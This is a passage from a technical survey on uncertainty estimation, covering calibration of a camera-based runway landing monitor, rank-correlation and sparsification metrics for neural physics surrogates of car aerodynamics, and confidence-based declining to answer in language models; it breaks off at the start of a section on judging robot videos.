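If the scale error is the same for every input, the engineer can correct the alarm by changing only its cut-off. In the one-residual example with a predicted deviation of 0.5 pixels, a cut-off of 3.92 restores the 5% false-alarm rate and the 98% detection rate. This also works for the full monitor, because multiplying every $\sigma_i$ by the same number doesn't change which pose fits best. The residuals therefore stay the same, and every $T$ changes by the same factor. A cut-off fitted on fault-free validation images then gives the same alarms as calibrated predictions would. As with a classifier that withholds answers, only the order matters, in this case the order of $T$ across images.

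But fitting a cut-off for very rare false alarms takes a lot of data. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the engineer would need about 300,000 independent images with no alarms. With 1,261 images and no alarms, she could claim only that the rate is below 0.24%. Valentin and colleagues found that the values of $T$ on their validation images closely matched the chi-squared curve, but so few images can't test the curve's far end.

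She therefore has to assume that the errors stay Gaussian well beyond what she has observed. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested a different kind of error in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*. Three quarters of the errors had a standard deviation of 1 and a quarter had a standard deviation of 3, which makes the overall value about 1.73. If a network predicted 1.73 every time, a one-residual test meant to give 5% false alarms would give 6.5%, which is close. A test meant to give 1 false alarm in 100,000 would give about 1 in 370. The predicted standard deviation is right on average, but very large errors are far more common than they would be in a Gaussian distribution with that standard deviation.

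Runway corners may be less prone to this problem than other targets. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to networks that locate body joints or runway corners. A Gaussian fitted the errors well on Airbus's collection of more than a million real landing images. For body joints, where the network may confuse a left leg with a right one, a heavy-tailed distribution fitted much better than a Gaussian.

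### Scale errors that vary between images

A single cut-off cannot correct a scale error that varies between inputs. Suppose half of the images are clear, with a true standard deviation of 1 pixel, and half are hazy, with a true standard deviation of 4. The network predicts a standard deviation of 2.0 pixels for every clear image and 2.1 for every hazy one. It ranks the two groups perfectly, but it is underconfident on clear images and overconfident on hazy ones. The table again uses one residual per image.

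| Monitor | False alarms, clear | False alarms, hazy | 4-pixel faults detected, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, cut-off 1.96 | 5% | 5% | 98% |
| Wrong predictions, cut-off 1.96 | 0.01% | 30% | 53% |
| Wrong predictions, cut-off refitted to 3.13 | almost none | 10% | 1% |

The refitted cut-off achieves the intended average false-alarm rate of 5%. But almost all the alarms come from hazy images, and the monitor is nearly useless on clear ones.

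In this example, the engineer could recalibrate the predictions themselves, since labelled images would show that a prediction of 2.0 pixels should be 1 and a prediction of 2.1 should be 4. Recalibration would not work if the network predicted 2 pixels for both groups. She would then need other information, such as a measurement of visibility, to tell them apart.

A calibration curve over all images can hide such errors, so *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes repeating the calibration tests on subgroups of images that share a feature.

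A similar failure occurred on real images when Klushyn and colleagues tested their system on a foggy approach to Charlotte, in conditions unlike its training data. The network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties did not consistently reflect this. A RAIM check could still catch some of these failures, because a large error divided by a small predicted deviation gives a large $T$, but only if the wrong corners also disagreed with one another.

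The scale can also be wrong for only one corner of an image. The solver then gives that corner too much or too little weight, which makes the position estimate itself less accurate, and changing the cut-off doesn't correct this error.

### Faults that leave the corners in agreement

Valentin and colleagues tested the alarm on their validation images by simulating the mistake from their example, in which the position of the far end of the runway is off by 184 m. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separated from those of normal images. This fault is large, so the test provides little evidence about whether the alarm would detect smaller ones.

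The monitor can miss even a large fault if a different pose fits the predicted corners. If the network shifts all four corners in the same way, the solver can find a slightly different pose from which the corners would appear in those positions. The residuals are then close to zero, so $T$ is small however well calibrated the predictions are. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor gets worse as the errors of different corners become more correlated, and that it can detect nothing if they are perfectly correlated.

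Valentin and colleagues had already observed such correlations in real measurements in 2024. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7 between corners, treating the errors as independent made the position estimates look more precise than they were.

With only four corners, the monitor can miss simultaneous errors in two of them. The two correct corners provide four measurements for six unknowns, so many poses fit them, and each pose implies different positions for the other two corners. If the wrong predictions match one of these poses, the test detects no conflict. The 184 m fault was still detectable even though it affected both far corners, but Bruvik and colleagues count on detecting only single-corner faults unless the network locates more points, such as markings along the runway.

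### Calibrated but too imprecise

Calibrated predictions can still be too imprecise to use, so Valentin and colleagues also report sharpness, or how small the predicted standard deviations are. In their system, a typical standard deviation was about 1 pixel.

Suppose instead that the network predicted a standard deviation of 10 pixels and its errors were that large. The one-residual test would still have 5% false alarms, but it would detect a 4-pixel fault only 7% of the time. It would also accept most images, because it divides each error by the predicted standard deviation, and large errors divided by a large deviation give ordinary values. The aircraft needs a separate check on whether the position is accurate enough.

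In aviation, this check uses a protection level, a bound on the position error that should hold with a very high probability even if the alarm has missed a fault. The aircraft uses the camera's position only while the protection level is below an alert limit, the largest error it can safely tolerate. Bruvik and colleagues calculate the protection level in each direction as

$$\mathrm{PL}=g\lambda+k\,\sigma_{\text{pos}}.$$

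The first term covers an undetected fault. Here $\lambda$ is the largest disagreement, in standard deviations, that the alarm could plausibly miss, and $g$ converts it into metres for the most harmful fault in a single corner. The second term covers ordinary noise. Here $\sigma_{\text{pos}}$ is the standard deviation of the position, and $k$ depends on the required probability.

In the simulation, the corner errors had a standard deviation of 1 pixel and the predictions were exactly calibrated. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level along the flight path was still more than 700 m, because moving towards the runway from that far away barely changes how its four corners look. The protection level fell below 140 m when another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation. At 1 km, using 30 points instead of 4 reduced it from over 400 m to under 26 m.

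Both terms are proportional to the pixel standard deviations, so if the network predicts half the true values, the protection level falls from 700 m to 350 m while the aircraft's real position error stays the same. Even if the scale error is constant, the engineer can't compensate by refitting the alert limit, because the limit is a distance in metres set by what is safe for the aircraft. She has to correct the predicted standard deviations instead.

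Correcting the uncertainty estimates in pixels may not be enough. Klushyn and colleagues found that their uncertainties were less well calibrated for the aircraft's position than for the runway corners. They attribute this to the disproportionate effect of small pixel errors at long range, and to their calculation treating the camera's settings as exact. Bruvik and colleagues also had to assume how often the network gets a corner badly wrong, and chose 1 in 10,000 without supporting data. They say an operator would need to establish a limit on this rate and validate the network's calibration before relying on the protection levels.

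## Flagging inaccurate predictions of a physics simulation model

Engineers find the air pressure on a new car body by running a simulation that solves the airflow equations. A neural network trained on past simulations, called a surrogate, gives an approximate answer much faster. An engineer can turn the surrogate's uncertainty scores into error bars, which must be the right size, as in the landing monitor. She can also use the scores to choose which predictions to check with the full simulation. For that, the scores only need to rank the predictions well by likely error.

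### Three uncertainty scores for car bodies

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared three scores on simulated cars. They trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested them on 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. At every point on the surface, the network predicts the pressure and three components of the friction from the air. The scores were:

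- A Gaussian process, which replaces the network's last layer. Its uncertainty grows with the distance from the training data, as measured in the network's internal features. A small added network learns the typical size of the remaining error, and the total variance is the sum of the two.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per car, in a version that learns how often to switch off units in each layer.
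- An ensemble of five networks.

Nothing in the training of the dropout and ensemble scores fits their size to the actual errors, so it can easily be wrong.

To check the size of the uncertainty estimates, the researchers divided each error by its predicted standard deviation and took the root mean square (RMS) of these ratios. The RMS should be 1, and a higher value means overconfidence. They also counted how often the true value fell inside an interval meant to contain it 95% of the time. The table gives the results for fastbacks. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error size, calculated over each car's points and then averaged over cars and over the pressure and friction outputs.

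| Score | RMS ratio | Inside 95% interval | Inside after rescaling | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total | 1.25 | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0.73 |
| Dropout | 4.27 | 51.1% | 94.8% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble | 3.05 | 68.1% | 95.4% | 0.55 |

Dropout had the worst calibration, with errors more than four times as large as it predicted. Tangsali and colleagues conclude that the raw scale of its scores is unsuitable for intervals, but that ranking locations by score can still help to find high-error regions and decide which locations to review. On one estate car, for example, all three scores were high around the rear edge of the roof and the pillars next to it, where the pressure errors were largest.

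Rescaling almost completely corrected the intervals. For each output, the researchers multiplied all the standard deviations by one number, fitted on 100 further fastbacks. The multipliers ranged from 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout and from 1.2 to 1.4 for the Gaussian process. Rescaling didn't change the order of the standard deviations for each output, so the correlations stayed the same.

The Gaussian process's good raw scale came from the added network. The part based on distance from the training data was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation, and its rank correlation was lower, at 0.61.

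### Unfamiliar shapes and conditions

The rescaled intervals were less reliable on estates, which have a very different rear end. The Gaussian process had the best calibration before rescaling, but on estates its 95% intervals contained the true value only 91.1% of the time, compared with 92.9% for dropout and 94.7% for the ensemble. Its pressure error was 24% higher on estates than on fastbacks, but its predicted standard deviation was only 4% higher, so no fixed multiplier can correct the intervals for both body types.

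Uncertainty estimates can be much too small and still indicate which predictions are likely to have larger errors. Tangsali and colleagues rescaled the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates using airfoils at familiar angles to the wind, then tested it at steeper and shallower angles. The errors were 4.7 times as large as predicted, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was still 0.68.

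The uncertainty estimates ranked errors less well in simulated car crashes. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.35 for dropout, 0.21 for the Gaussian process's total uncertainty, and −0.10 for the distance-based part of that uncertainty. In two of the seven test crashes, the structure rebounded strongly, and the Gaussian process's errors were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, but its uncertainty was about the same. After rescaling, 93% of its 95% intervals contained the true value across all seven crashes, so the average calibration did not reveal the problem.

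### Sparsification curves

An engineer who can check only some cars with the full simulation needs to know how much the score would help her choose which ones. A sparsification curve measures this, much as a risk-coverage curve does. She removes the cars with the most uncertain predictions first and plots the root mean square error (RMSE) for the rest against the share removed. Dividing by the RMSE for all the cars makes the curve start at 1.

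She then compares this curve with an oracle's, which removes the cars with the largest actual errors first. If $S(f)$ and $S^*(f)$ are the heights of the two curves after removing a share $f$ of the cars, the area under the sparsification error curve is

$$\mathrm{AUSE}=\int_0^1\bigl(S(f)-S^*(f)\bigr)\,df.$$

Zero means that the score ordered the cars perfectly. Suppose four cars have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the score ranks the car with an error of 3 as the most uncertain, followed by the ones with errors of 4, 2 and 1. After one car is removed, the score's curve is at 0.97 and the oracle's is at 0.79. After two are removed, both curves are at 0.58, because the same two cars have been removed in each case.

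Tangsali and colleagues used each car's average pressure uncertainty as its score and got these AUSE values:

| Score | Fastback | Notchback | Estate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| Dropout | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| Ensemble | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

They describe the benefit of reviewing cars this way as modest and the differences between methods as not decisive. On estates, the Gaussian process had the best rank correlation within cars (0.71) but the worst AUSE for choosing between cars. A full simulation recalculates the whole car, so an engineer who knows which parts of a car are doubtful still does not know which cars to simulate.

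Someone using the model often wants only one number per car, the drag. They can estimate its uncertainty by adding up the variances at all the points as if the errors there were independent. Calculating the drag separately for each network in the ensemble instead keeps the correlations between points, and this changed the standard deviation of the drag by a factor of 15 to 22. With dropout, the factor was only about 1.1. None of the methods produced drag uncertainties that were related to drag error consistently enough to rank the methods.

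### How high a correlation can be

Even an uncertainty score that is exactly right can have a low correlation with error, because the size of each individual error is partly random. A correlation of 0.73 or 0.25 is therefore not enough on its own to judge whether a score is good or bad.

Suppose each error is $e=\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal random number and the score is the true standard deviation $\sigma$. Across inputs, $\sigma$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $v$, and it is independent of $Z$. The average of $|Z|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.798, and the average of $Z^2$ is 1. The covariance between the score and the absolute error is then

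$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,|e|)=E|Z|\;\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)=0.798\,v^2,$$

and the variance of the absolute error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(|e|)=E[\sigma^2]\,E[Z^2]-\bigl(E[\sigma]\,E|Z|\bigr)^2=1+v^2-\frac{2}{\pi}\approx v^2+0.363.$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

$$\mathrm{corr}(\sigma,|e|)=\frac{0.798\,v}{\sqrt{v^2+0.363}}.$$

This never exceeds 0.80, however much $\sigma$ varies, and it falls to zero when every input has the same $\sigma$.

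Spearman's correlation behaves a little differently because it uses only ranks. If two predictions have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, then

$$P(|e_1|>|e_2|)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

A prediction with twice the standard deviation of another therefore has the larger error only 70% of the time. Unlike the Pearson formula, the rank correlation depends on the whole distribution of $\sigma$, so the last column of the table assumes that $\log\sigma$ is normally distributed.

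| Spread $v$ | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

When the standard deviations differ enormously, they almost determine how the errors rank by size, so Spearman's correlation can approach 1. Pearson's correlation can't get that close to 1 because it also depends on the random sizes of the largest errors.

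A score can therefore be useful even if its correlation with the error is low. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 for half the inputs and 1.2 for the other half, so that $v$ is 0.2. The exact score then has a Pearson correlation of only 0.25 with the error, but it still gives correct intervals for every input, and withholding the less certain half of the predictions lowers the RMSE by 22%.

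There is also no minimum correlation that would suit every application. In a second dataset with $v=1$, a score might be so noisy that its correlation with the true $\sigma$ is only 0.6. If the noise is independent of the errors, the score's correlation with the absolute error is 0.6 × 0.68, or 0.41. With a fixed minimum of 0.3, this noisy score would pass and the exact score on the first dataset would fail. Whether a correlation is "sufficiently strong", as Sicking and colleagues put it, therefore also depends on how much the inputs vary in difficulty.

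The limits in the table may be too pessimistic for a surrogate, because they assume that nothing beyond $\sigma$ can be known about an error. The car simulations always give the same result for the same input, so a trained network's error at each point is fixed, and a better score could in principle predict it. The Gaussian process's rank correlation of 0.73 is above the table's 0.63 for $v=1$, so either the typical error varies a great deal across a car's surface, or the errors are more predictable than the calculation assumes.

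The limit also rises when each error is an average over many values. If the error is the RMS of 100 independent values with the same $\sigma$, most of the randomness averages out, and the exact score's Pearson correlation at $v=0.2$ rises from 0.25 to 0.94. Correlations for whole cars therefore can't be compared directly with correlations for single points.

### The dispute over rank correlation

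Chemists often judge uncertainty scores by their rank correlation with error. *Large-scale evaluation of k-fold cross-validation ensembles for uncertainty estimation*, for example, used it to measure how well the spread of 200 predictions reflected the size of the error. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, a 2024 review, uncertainty and error should rise together in a well-calibrated model.

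Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, argue that we should not expect even a good score to have a perfect rank correlation. They say that for random errors, $\sigma$ has a firm relation only to averages, with a mean absolute error of $0.798\,\sigma$ and an RMSE of $\sigma$. They therefore prefer to group predictions with similar uncertainties and compare each group's RMSE with its stated $\sigma$. In the example with standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2, this test would find RMSEs close to those values and confirm that the score is right, although the correlation of 0.25 makes it look poor.

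The criticism is correct, but it does not make rank correlation useless. When an engineer compares two scores on the same set of predictions, the random errors are the same for both, so the score with the higher correlation ranks those errors better. The grouping test, like other calibration tests, can also pass a score that is the same for every prediction. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses both kinds of measure. It checks the order of the uncertainty estimates with Spearman's correlation, and their size with the average relative gap between predicted and observed variance in 15 groups. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) still calls Spearman's correlation a standard measure of ranking.

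Researchers also disagree about whether sparsification is better than Spearman's correlation. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) discourages Spearman's correlation and recommends AUSE as more robust, arguing in part that Spearman's correlation converges to zero as the test set grows. This can't be true in general, because it converges to 0.44 in the example with $v=0.5$. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) prefers Spearman's correlation, because a more accurate model can have a lower AUSE even if its uncertainty is no better correlated with its errors. Tangsali and colleagues remove the effect of differences in overall error size by dividing each curve by its starting value.

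However, AUSE has the same problem with random errors as rank correlation. If every input has the same $\sigma$, even the exact score can't separate large errors from small ones, so its curve stays at 1. The oracle removes the largest actual errors first, and its curve falls to 0.38 once half of the predictions are gone. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, argues that such an oracle is unrealistic and proposes a reference curve that assumes each error is a random draw with the stated standard deviation. After each removal, the RMSE of the remaining predictions should equal the RMS of their stated uncertainties. This reference depends on the size of the scores, so it tests calibration as well as order. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) also advises strongly against the oracle for scores meant to be standard deviations.

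### Correlations within and between images

An uncertainty score's correlation with error can differ greatly depending on which outputs are compared. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes a model trained to predict hidden patches of an image as internal features instead of pixels. The model makes 50 predictions for each patch, and their variance is the uncertainty score. The rank correlation between this score and the error was 0.33 across patches pooled from all images, but it averaged only 0.16 within single images and was positive in 76% of them.

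Pooling can raise the correlation because some images are harder than others. Suppose an easy image has patches with errors of 1, 2 and 3 and uncertainties of 3, 2 and 1, while a hard image has errors of 4, 5 and 6 and uncertainties of 6, 5 and 4. The correlation within each image is −1, but the pooled correlation is 0.54 because the hard image has higher errors and higher uncertainties throughout. Someone could use these uncertainties to choose which image to review, but she would pick the wrong patches within it. Giakoumoglou and colleagues similarly conclude that their own score indicates how difficult a prediction is but does not reliably locate the errors. An engineer who wants to remove doubtful regions from an image mask, as in the earlier case, needs the correlation within images.

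Time can inflate the correlation between a score and the error, just as image difficulty can. A surrogate that predicts a flow step by step takes its own predictions as input, so its error usually grows with every step. Any score that also grows with every step will correlate with the error, even if it doesn't distinguish accurate runs from inaccurate ones. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) therefore compares different runs at the same step as well as different steps of the same run.

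One score for flagging inaccurate predictions uses a model that can step a simulation forwards or backwards in time. The model predicts a number of steps ahead, then runs back the same number, and the score measures how far it ends up from its starting point. On 50 test simulations of a magnetised fluid, the score's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.91 and 0.98 when comparing runs at the same step, and averaged 0.69 when comparing steps within a run. The correlation could be so high partly because each error was an average over many values.

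On a simulation of mixing gas layers, the correlation across runs was only 0.11. These runs differed much less in difficulty, and Scheinker calculated that the highest correlation he could have observed with this score was about 0.12. With 72 runs, 0.11 is also compatible with no correlation. The score had little practical use there because the number of steps alone predicted the error almost as well as possible.

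### Turning a ranking into error sizes

Scheinker converted the distance left over after a round trip into an error bar. On the training simulations, he fitted one curve to predict the logarithm of the error from the logarithm of the score, and another to predict how much the error varies around that prediction. On the 50 test simulations, the true error was within a factor of 1.14 of the predicted error for 68% of the points and within a factor of 1.29 for 95%. For a version that used only the number of steps, those factors were 1.41 and 1.92.

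The conversion was less accurate for long runs. After 40 steps or more, the predicted ranges could be badly calibrated at a given step, although they were close to correct on average over all steps. On another benchmark, of turbulent flow, errors were on average 4.8 times as large on new simulations as on the training ones, so Scheinker fitted the curve on separate validation simulations. The rank correlation at a fixed step was lower on this benchmark, between 0.32 and 0.59, and error bars based on the score were no better calibrated than ones based on the number of steps.

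A simpler correction can fail even on familiar data. Ray and Jug (2026), in *BEACON*, restored blurred or noisy microscope images and used the variation between several restorations as the uncertainty of each pixel. They sorted the pixels into groups by uncertainty, compared each group's predicted error with its actual RMSE, and fitted a straight line to correct the difference. The results varied between the four datasets they tested:

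- On two sets of organoid images, the raw uncertainties were too low, especially where they were highest. The correction brought most of them close to the actual errors.
- On images of the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside cells, the raw uncertainties were too low in the middle of the range and too high at the top. Large deviations remained after the correction.
- On images of microtubules, thin filaments inside cells, the raw uncertainties were already about right except at the top, where they were too high. The correction made them too high at the bottom and too low at the top.

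A curve fitted on validation data can correct the uncertainty estimates when their relation to the actual error is nonlinear, which a straight line can't do. The correction keeps the predictions ranked in the same order if the actual error never falls as the estimated uncertainty rises.

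## Language models that decline to answer

A program built on a language model can decline to answer a question when the model's confidence is low, much as an image classifier can withhold a label. As before, a threshold works if answers with higher uncertainty are wrong more often. That condition is harder to check for free-form answers, which can be partly right, and for questions with several good answers.

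### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a softmax probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer $y$ with $L$ tokens to a question $x$, the engineer can multiply the token probabilities, or take their geometric mean so that long answers don't get a lower score just for being long:

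$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}P(y_\ell\mid x,y_{<\ell}),\qquad \bar P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)^{1/L}$$

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) point out in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* that the many unimportant tokens in the working can distort the average, so some researchers use only the tokens of the final answer.

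The engineer can also prompt the model to write its confidence as a number, such as "90%", even when she has no access to the token probabilities. But the number is generated text, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that it depends heavily on the format of the prompt.

Another method is to generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before calculating the entropy, because comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 45% of the time, "It's Paris" 45% of the time and "Lyon" 10% of the time. The entropy is 0.95 if each wording counts separately, but 0.33 if the two versions of Paris count as one answer. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating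 one.

### Multiple-choice questions

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested the answer-token probability, which is the probability a model assigns to the letter it chooses. They gave 14 chat models up to 6,000 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, with two phrasings of the instructions. A program searched each response for the chosen letter and recorded its probability.

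Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not noticeably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). But the more accurate models were better at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and error AUROC. Plaut and colleagues expect this ranking to improve as models become more capable, but not calibration. The prediction about calibration is less certain, because with only 14 models, a correlation of −0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.67 to 0.36.

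They then let the models decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer cost $c$ points. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, a model with calibrated confidence should answer only when its probability $p$ of being correct satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

For $c=2$ this threshold is 67%. The models were too overconfident for it to be useful, so the researchers fitted a threshold for each model on 20 labelled questions. The table shows the results for $c=2$, with points given per 100 questions.

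| Model | Accuracy | Error AUROC | Points, always answering | Points, with declining | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 | 95.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 27.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |

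SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked its answers better and gained about three times as many points from declining. Falcon's large gain is less impressive, because any model can score 0 by declining every question. Five of the 14 models still scored below 0.

Twenty questions were almost enough to fit the threshold for the stronger models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.2 with a threshold fitted on twenty questions and 66.0 with one fitted on half of all the questions. With a threshold fitted on ten questions, it gained nothing from declining to answer.

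### Newer models and free-form answers

These models are now old, but later studies have found similar results. *Know When You're Wrong*, discussed earlier, reports good ranking and poor calibration in newer open models. Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models: five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, two Nemotron models, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions with short free-form answers.

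One study estimated each answer's self-consistency, the probability that the model would give an equivalent answer if it tried again, by generating 100 further answers to each question. Across 36 combinations of model and task, answers with higher self-consistency were correct more often. Part of this relation could come from differences between tasks, since an easy task tends to produce answers that are both consistent and correct.

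*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) evaluates uncertainty scores using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is 0 for a random ranking of answers and 1 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-14B's free-form answers to TriviaQA trivia questions, a score based on answer probability had a PRR of 0.74, and semantic entropy had 0.64. On AmbigQA, where more than half of the questions are ambiguous, the values fell to 0.48 and 0.42. The researchers chose some settings using the same questions, so these figures may be slightly too high.

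The ranking result therefore extends to free-form answers and to models from 2025. None of these experiments includes the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Rank-calibration

A free-form answer can be partly right, so researchers often grade it on a scale, for example by how much of its wording it shares with a reference answer. To compute the error AUROC, they must then choose a cut-off between right and wrong, and that choice can change the result. When Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA, answer probability looked worse than the other uncertainty scores with a cut-off below 0.2 but was the best with a cut-off above 0.8.

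They propose a test that needs no cut-off. Let $A$ be the quality of an answer, and let $m(u)=E[A\mid U=u]$ be the average quality of answers with uncertainty $u$. The score is rank-calibrated if $m(u)$ falls as $u$ rises. An answer among the 10% least uncertain should then have an expected quality among the top 10%. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average difference between these two positions:

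$$\mathrm{RCE}=E_U\Bigl|P_{U'}\bigl(m(U')\ge m(U)\bigr)-P_{U'}(U'\le U)\Bigr|$$

$U'$ is the uncertainty of a second answer drawn independently. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10%, 1% and 30% at low, medium and high uncertainty, the low and medium groups are each out of position by a third of the ranking and the high group is in the right place, so the RCE is 2/9, or about 0.22.

If each answer is either right or wrong, some decreasing function converts a rank-calibrated uncertainty score into a calibrated confidence. Huang and colleagues also prove that rank-calibration error (RCE) and expected calibration error (ECE) can vary independently. For any two values above 0 and up to 0.5, some confidence score has the first as its RCE and the second as its ECE.

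The table shows the RCE of three scores for Llama-2-7b-chat. Pairwise disagreement is one minus the average similarity in meaning between sampled answers.

| Dataset | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| Natural Questions | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.035 |
| SQuAD | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.179 |

Answer probability was the best of the three scores on TriviaQA and SQuAD but by far the worst on Natural Questions, so an engineer can't assume that a score that worked on one set of questions will work on another.

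A low RCE doesn't guarantee that a score is useful for declining, because the measure ignores how much the quality falls. If accuracy drops steadily from 61% for the least uncertain answers to 59% for the most uncertain, the RCE is 0 but the error AUROC is only about 0.51. A constant score also has an RCE of 0 under the formula, since every answer ties with every other. (The estimate that Huang and colleagues use in practice sorts answers into equal-sized bins. It would give a constant score an error of about 0.5 if the ties were split at random.)

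### When every answer is "90%"

Ties are a practical problem for stated confidence if a model uses only a few round numbers. As with the ties that binning creates, a threshold has to treat all answers with the same number alike. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with these stated confidences:

| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 1 |
| 90% | 51 | 9 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |

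Answers with higher scores are more often correct, so the score is rank-calibrated. But in 36% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, both answers have the same score, and the error AUROC is only 0.73. If another score could put the correct answers first among answers with the same score, the AUROC would rise to 0.91.

The ties also limit coverage. The program can answer only 20, 80 or all 100 questions, with error rates of 5%, 12.5% and 20%. If the maximum error rate is 10%, it can answer only the 20 questions with a stated confidence of 95%. Adding a random third of the "90%" group would bring the expected error rate to exactly 10%, but the program would then answer some questions and decline others for no reason a user could understand. Ranking the answers within each group by token probability would be better if that probability is related to error.

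Sampling can produce ties too. If a model would give the same answer to a question 95% of the time, ten samples will all agree with a probability of 60%. If it would give the same answer to another question 80% of the time, ten samples will all agree with a probability of 11%. When both sets of samples agree completely, both answers get the lowest possible uncertainty. More samples would separate them but take more computation.

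### Consistent errors in clinical text

Agreement among samples can also be a poor guide because a model can repeat the same mistake. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) compared several scores in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, where models assigned published case reports to one of seven diagnostic classes. The results are averages over six open models: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama3-Med42-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Orca-2-7B and AlpaCare-LLaMA-7B.

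| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Error AUROC | Error rate at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 46.4% | 0.333 | 0.760 | 47.9% |
| Stated confidence | 53.6% | 0.157 | 0.695 | 40.1% |
| Agreement across eight prompts | 52.0% | 0.213 | 0.694 | 42.5% |
| Agreement among samples | 76.7% | 0.187 | 0.584 | 21.1% |

The methods differ in accuracy because each also chooses the diagnosis in its own way. Sampling was by far the most accurate, but its error AUROC was only 0.584 and was no better than chance for at least one model. The softmax had the best ranking even though its calibration was the worst.

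The program declined the 20% of cases with the highest uncertainty. With the softmax, about 76% of the declined cases were errors, compared with 54% if it had declined at random. With sampling, only about 32% were errors, compared with 23% at random, so declining reduced that method's error rate only from 23.3% to 21.1%.

Sharma and colleagues explain that a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong if every sample shares a bias from the prompt or lacks the same piece of evidence. The low randomness in sampling (a temperature of 0.2) may have contributed, since it makes repeated answers more alike and probably created many ties.

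Even so, sampling had the lowest error rate of the four methods at 80% coverage, because it made fewer errors to begin with. An engineer could keep the diagnoses from sampling but look for a better score to decide which to send to a doctor. In a test with the Mistral model, a simple classifier that compared numerical summaries of the texts' meaning had 96.4% accuracy and an error AUROC of 0.950.

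### Judging videos of robots

Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty could show when to distrust its judgements of robot videos. Their system, *VISOR*, has a model judge from video frames whether a simulated robot arm completed its task, and how well. They ran GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash ten times each on 1,032 videos, half of which showed failures.

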